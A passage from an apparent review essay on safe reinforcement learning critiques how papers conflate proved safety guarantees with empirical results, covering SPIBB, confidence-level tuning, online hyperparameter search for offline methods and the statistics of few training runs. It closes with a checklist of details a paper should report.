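| Berducci and Grosu: "guaranteed upper bound" | Normally distributed average cost, one candidate | Cart-pole, repeated tests allowed | Mean and spread of return and cost over five runs |
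| Hu and colleagues: "monotonic performance enhancement" | Unbiasedness of weighted returns | Simulated driving, repeated bootstrap tests | Learning curves, success in 100 test episodes |
| *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*: "directly validates" | Performance in the limit of training | Safety Gymnasium, finite training | Safety and task performance |
| Hazra and colleagues: "theoretical guarantees" | Worst-case distance from the optimum | Benchmark environments | Comparison with other safe algorithms |
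| *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*: "guaranteeing, with high probability, a safe policy" | Fixed dataset, known safe and unsafe states | SPI with and without a shield | Average and worst-case performance |
| Chittepu and colleagues: "High-Confidence Safety Constraints" | Normally distributed average cost | Language model with 1.5 billion parameters | 30 trials judged by the learned cost model |

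A short note is enough to distinguish a tabular guarantee from an empirical result with neural networks. In a table of earlier robust methods, Mandal and colleagues describe one as "Tabular theory; neural function approximation is empirical". They also note that Wang and Zou's theorem for function approximation concerns a stationary point of a policy-evaluation objective, rather than the best robust values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial text, lists as a common pitfall the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks.

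Even a theorem about neural networks may not describe how people train them. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) observes that recent analyses of deep Q-learning commonly assume independent data, while real agents learn from consecutive steps. It calls the result "a mismatch between theoretical guarantees and practical implications". *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says it leaves out most deep learning practice and provides no audited software for computing certificates.

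*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that "Deep RL lacks comparable guarantees". This is fair about convergence, the survey's main concern, but too broad for safety, because testing a finished policy doesn't require a theory of how the network learned.

### Results from a different algorithm

A paper can prove a theorem about one algorithm and report its best results with another. Laroche and colleagues do this openly with the looser variant of SPIBB. They say that they gave up the guarantee to get better performance, and they show the two versions separately. Berducci and Grosu prove their theorem for two algorithms, one of which trains inside a learned model, but their safe-improvement experiment covers only the other.

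Changing a competitor's algorithm can also make a comparison harder to interpret. Two of the methods in Laroche and colleagues' tabular experiments, worst-case planning and the reward penalty, include a final safety test. The test failed every time, but Laroche and colleagues reported the policies' performance anyway, as they disclose. Worst-case planning produced terrible policies on the grid, but anyone who followed the test would have kept the baseline and lost nothing. SPIBB's advantage over the complete method, with the test included, was that it found improvements that method could not certify.

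### Confidence as a tuning parameter

The failure probability $\delta$ is meant to express how much risk the user accepts. In the same experiments, Laroche and colleagues searched over $\delta$ for the high-confidence method of Thomas and colleagues and reported the best-performing value, 0.9. At that setting, the lower bound may exceed the true return 90% of the time. This gave the method its best chance on performance, but the results don't show how the method behaves at the 5% risk a cautious user might choose. Scholl and colleagues' comparison at $\delta=1$ had the same problem.

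Hu and colleagues recommend adjusting the confidence level to balance faster improvement against stability. They tried 70%, 80% and 90%, and found that higher confidence led to fewer updates and steadier progress. This is useful engineering advice, but if a user changes the level after seeing the results, the final confidence level no longer describes the risk of the whole procedure.

### Offline methods tuned online

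Researchers often choose an offline algorithm's settings, such as penalty weights and learning rates, by running the resulting policies in the simulator used for the final test.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, measured how much this matters. They define the online evaluation budget as the number of policies someone can deploy before choosing one. They used published scores for each algorithm's settings to calculate the expected score of the best policy in a random sample of a given size. The table shows some of their results for a simulated hopping robot. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions, and PLAS is another offline algorithm.

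| Algorithm | Settings tried | One policy | Best of three | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,507 |
| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 24 | 78 |

A paper that reported only the last column would put CQL 30% ahead of behaviour cloning, but with one deployment CQL is 1% behind. Behaviour cloning's expected scores imply that its three policies scored about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. These average 1,794, so selecting the best adds 385 points without improving any policy.

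The search itself is a safety problem because finding CQL's best setting this way meant running 30 policies, including the bad ones. SPI is meant to protect the user from the first deployment.

But tuning without online tests is hard. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that the most important setting is probably how closely the new policy must follow the old one. Choosing it offline would require knowing when the offline estimates stop being trustworthy, which is the original problem. The paper proposes letting the user adjust this setting while the policy is running.

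In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) distinguish training one policy and deploying it from training many and choosing among them online, and conclude that many papers implicitly do the latter. They also found that earlier model-based methods copied the rule for ending an episode from the target environment. This rule specifies exactly which states count as a fall or a crash, which a fixed dataset may not reveal. The researchers kept this practice for comparability but advise others to drop it.

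The proposed protocol fixes each method's range of settings across all datasets and counts every test episode. It trains 20 policies, repeatedly draws eight of them, and simulates choosing among the eight from one noisy episode at a time. For each number of test episodes, it reports the true average return of the policy that looks best so far. No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. Outside the locomotion tasks, MOPO, MOReL and a related model-based method never ranked above sixth of ten and failed to beat behaviour cloning.

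More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. Jackson and colleagues traced this to "distractor" policies, with a lower average return but occasional very high scores. Suppose a steady policy always scores 80, while a distractor scores 100 in 40% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 64. After one episode each, a single distractor beats the steady policy 40% of the time. With seven distractors, at least one does so 97% of the time. A short search can therefore favour the erratic policies that a safety-conscious user most wants to avoid.

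Newer work has begun to adopt the protocol. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the expected success rate on a simulated maze task is 80% after 35 evaluation episodes and 84% after 200. Readers can compare those episode counts with the number of trials they could run.

### Five runs and three hundred

Safety claims are usually about rare failures, and a handful of training runs can reveal little about those. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

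$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Berducci and Grosu's cart-pole experiment used five runs. Even if all five were clean, the failure rate could be as high as 45%. Supporting their $\delta$ of 0.05 by experiment alone would take 59 clean runs, or 93 runs with one failure. Hu and colleagues' driving policy avoided collisions in the emergency scenarios, but even 100 clean test episodes would still allow a collision rate of 3%.

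The runs also have to be independent in the way the claim requires. SPIBB-DQN's 300 runs shared 20 datasets, so even if none had failed, they would not have shown that the risk of an unlucky dataset is at most 1%.

Averages can hide failures too. Suppose that at every update, four of five runs gain 2 points and the other loses 4. The average rises by 0.8, although a fifth of the updates make the policy worse. On the SPIBB grid, the reward-penalty method had one of the best means but some catastrophic runs when datasets were small. Ten runs would be too few to measure the worst 1%, but Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times, so they could see these failures by averaging the worst 1,000 runs.

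In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and others warned that researchers were drawing conclusions from average scores over a few runs without accounting for uncertainty. They recommended confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. Delgrange and colleagues follow this advice, which makes their comparison of typical performance more reliable. But the interquartile mean is a poor measure of safety because it ignores the worst results. With eight runs on each of 57 games, the 114 lowest scores could all fall to zero without changing it, though this would lower the ordinary mean, which Delgrange and colleagues also report.

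### What an uncertified result is worth

A proof can suggest a good design without covering the final program. In SPIBB's proof, the danger comes from rarely sampled actions, and copying the baseline on those actions also prevented most disasters in the helicopter task. Limiting researchers to methods whose proofs cover the whole implementation would rule out most of deep reinforcement learning, including methods that work well.

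Measurements can also be more informative than a theorem, as they were on the SPIBB grid, where the bound was vacuous. Berducci and Grosu's experiment is similarly useful, despite its five runs. With a learning rate ten times larger, the unprotected algorithm's cost fluctuated widely, while the version with the t-test improved steadily. This suggests that the test blocks many bad updates, but doesn't establish a 5% error rate.

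Experimental evidence applies to the environments and settings that the researchers tried, while a valid theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. If a paper calls both "guarantees", a reader can't tell whether moving the method to a new robot requires checking the assumptions or repeating the experiment.

### What a paper should state

The following details would let a reader tell a proved result from a measured one:

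- The exact algorithm that the theorem covers, and every difference between it and the program that produced the results.
- The value of the bound at the settings used in the experiments. If it allows the largest possible loss, the paper should say so.
- Measurements of whatever the theorem restricts. For *Deep SPI*, these would include the largest importance ratio in each update and the margin $\zeta$.
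- The value of $\delta$, when the researchers chose it, and how many candidates they tested on the same data. A t-test or bootstrap bound should be called approximate.
- The number of policies and episodes run in the target environment before the final choice, with the expected score for a single deployment. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's method calculates this from scores that a search over settings has already produced.
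- The number of failures and of independent runs or datasets, with an upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

Most of this can be said in a sentence or two. Laroche and colleagues could have written that, with suitable thresholds, SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline both on average and in the worst tenth of 300 helicopter runs, and that their safety theorem doesn't cover the neural network. Hu and colleagues could have written that their planner accepts an update only if it passes an approximate 90% test, and that average return rose during training.
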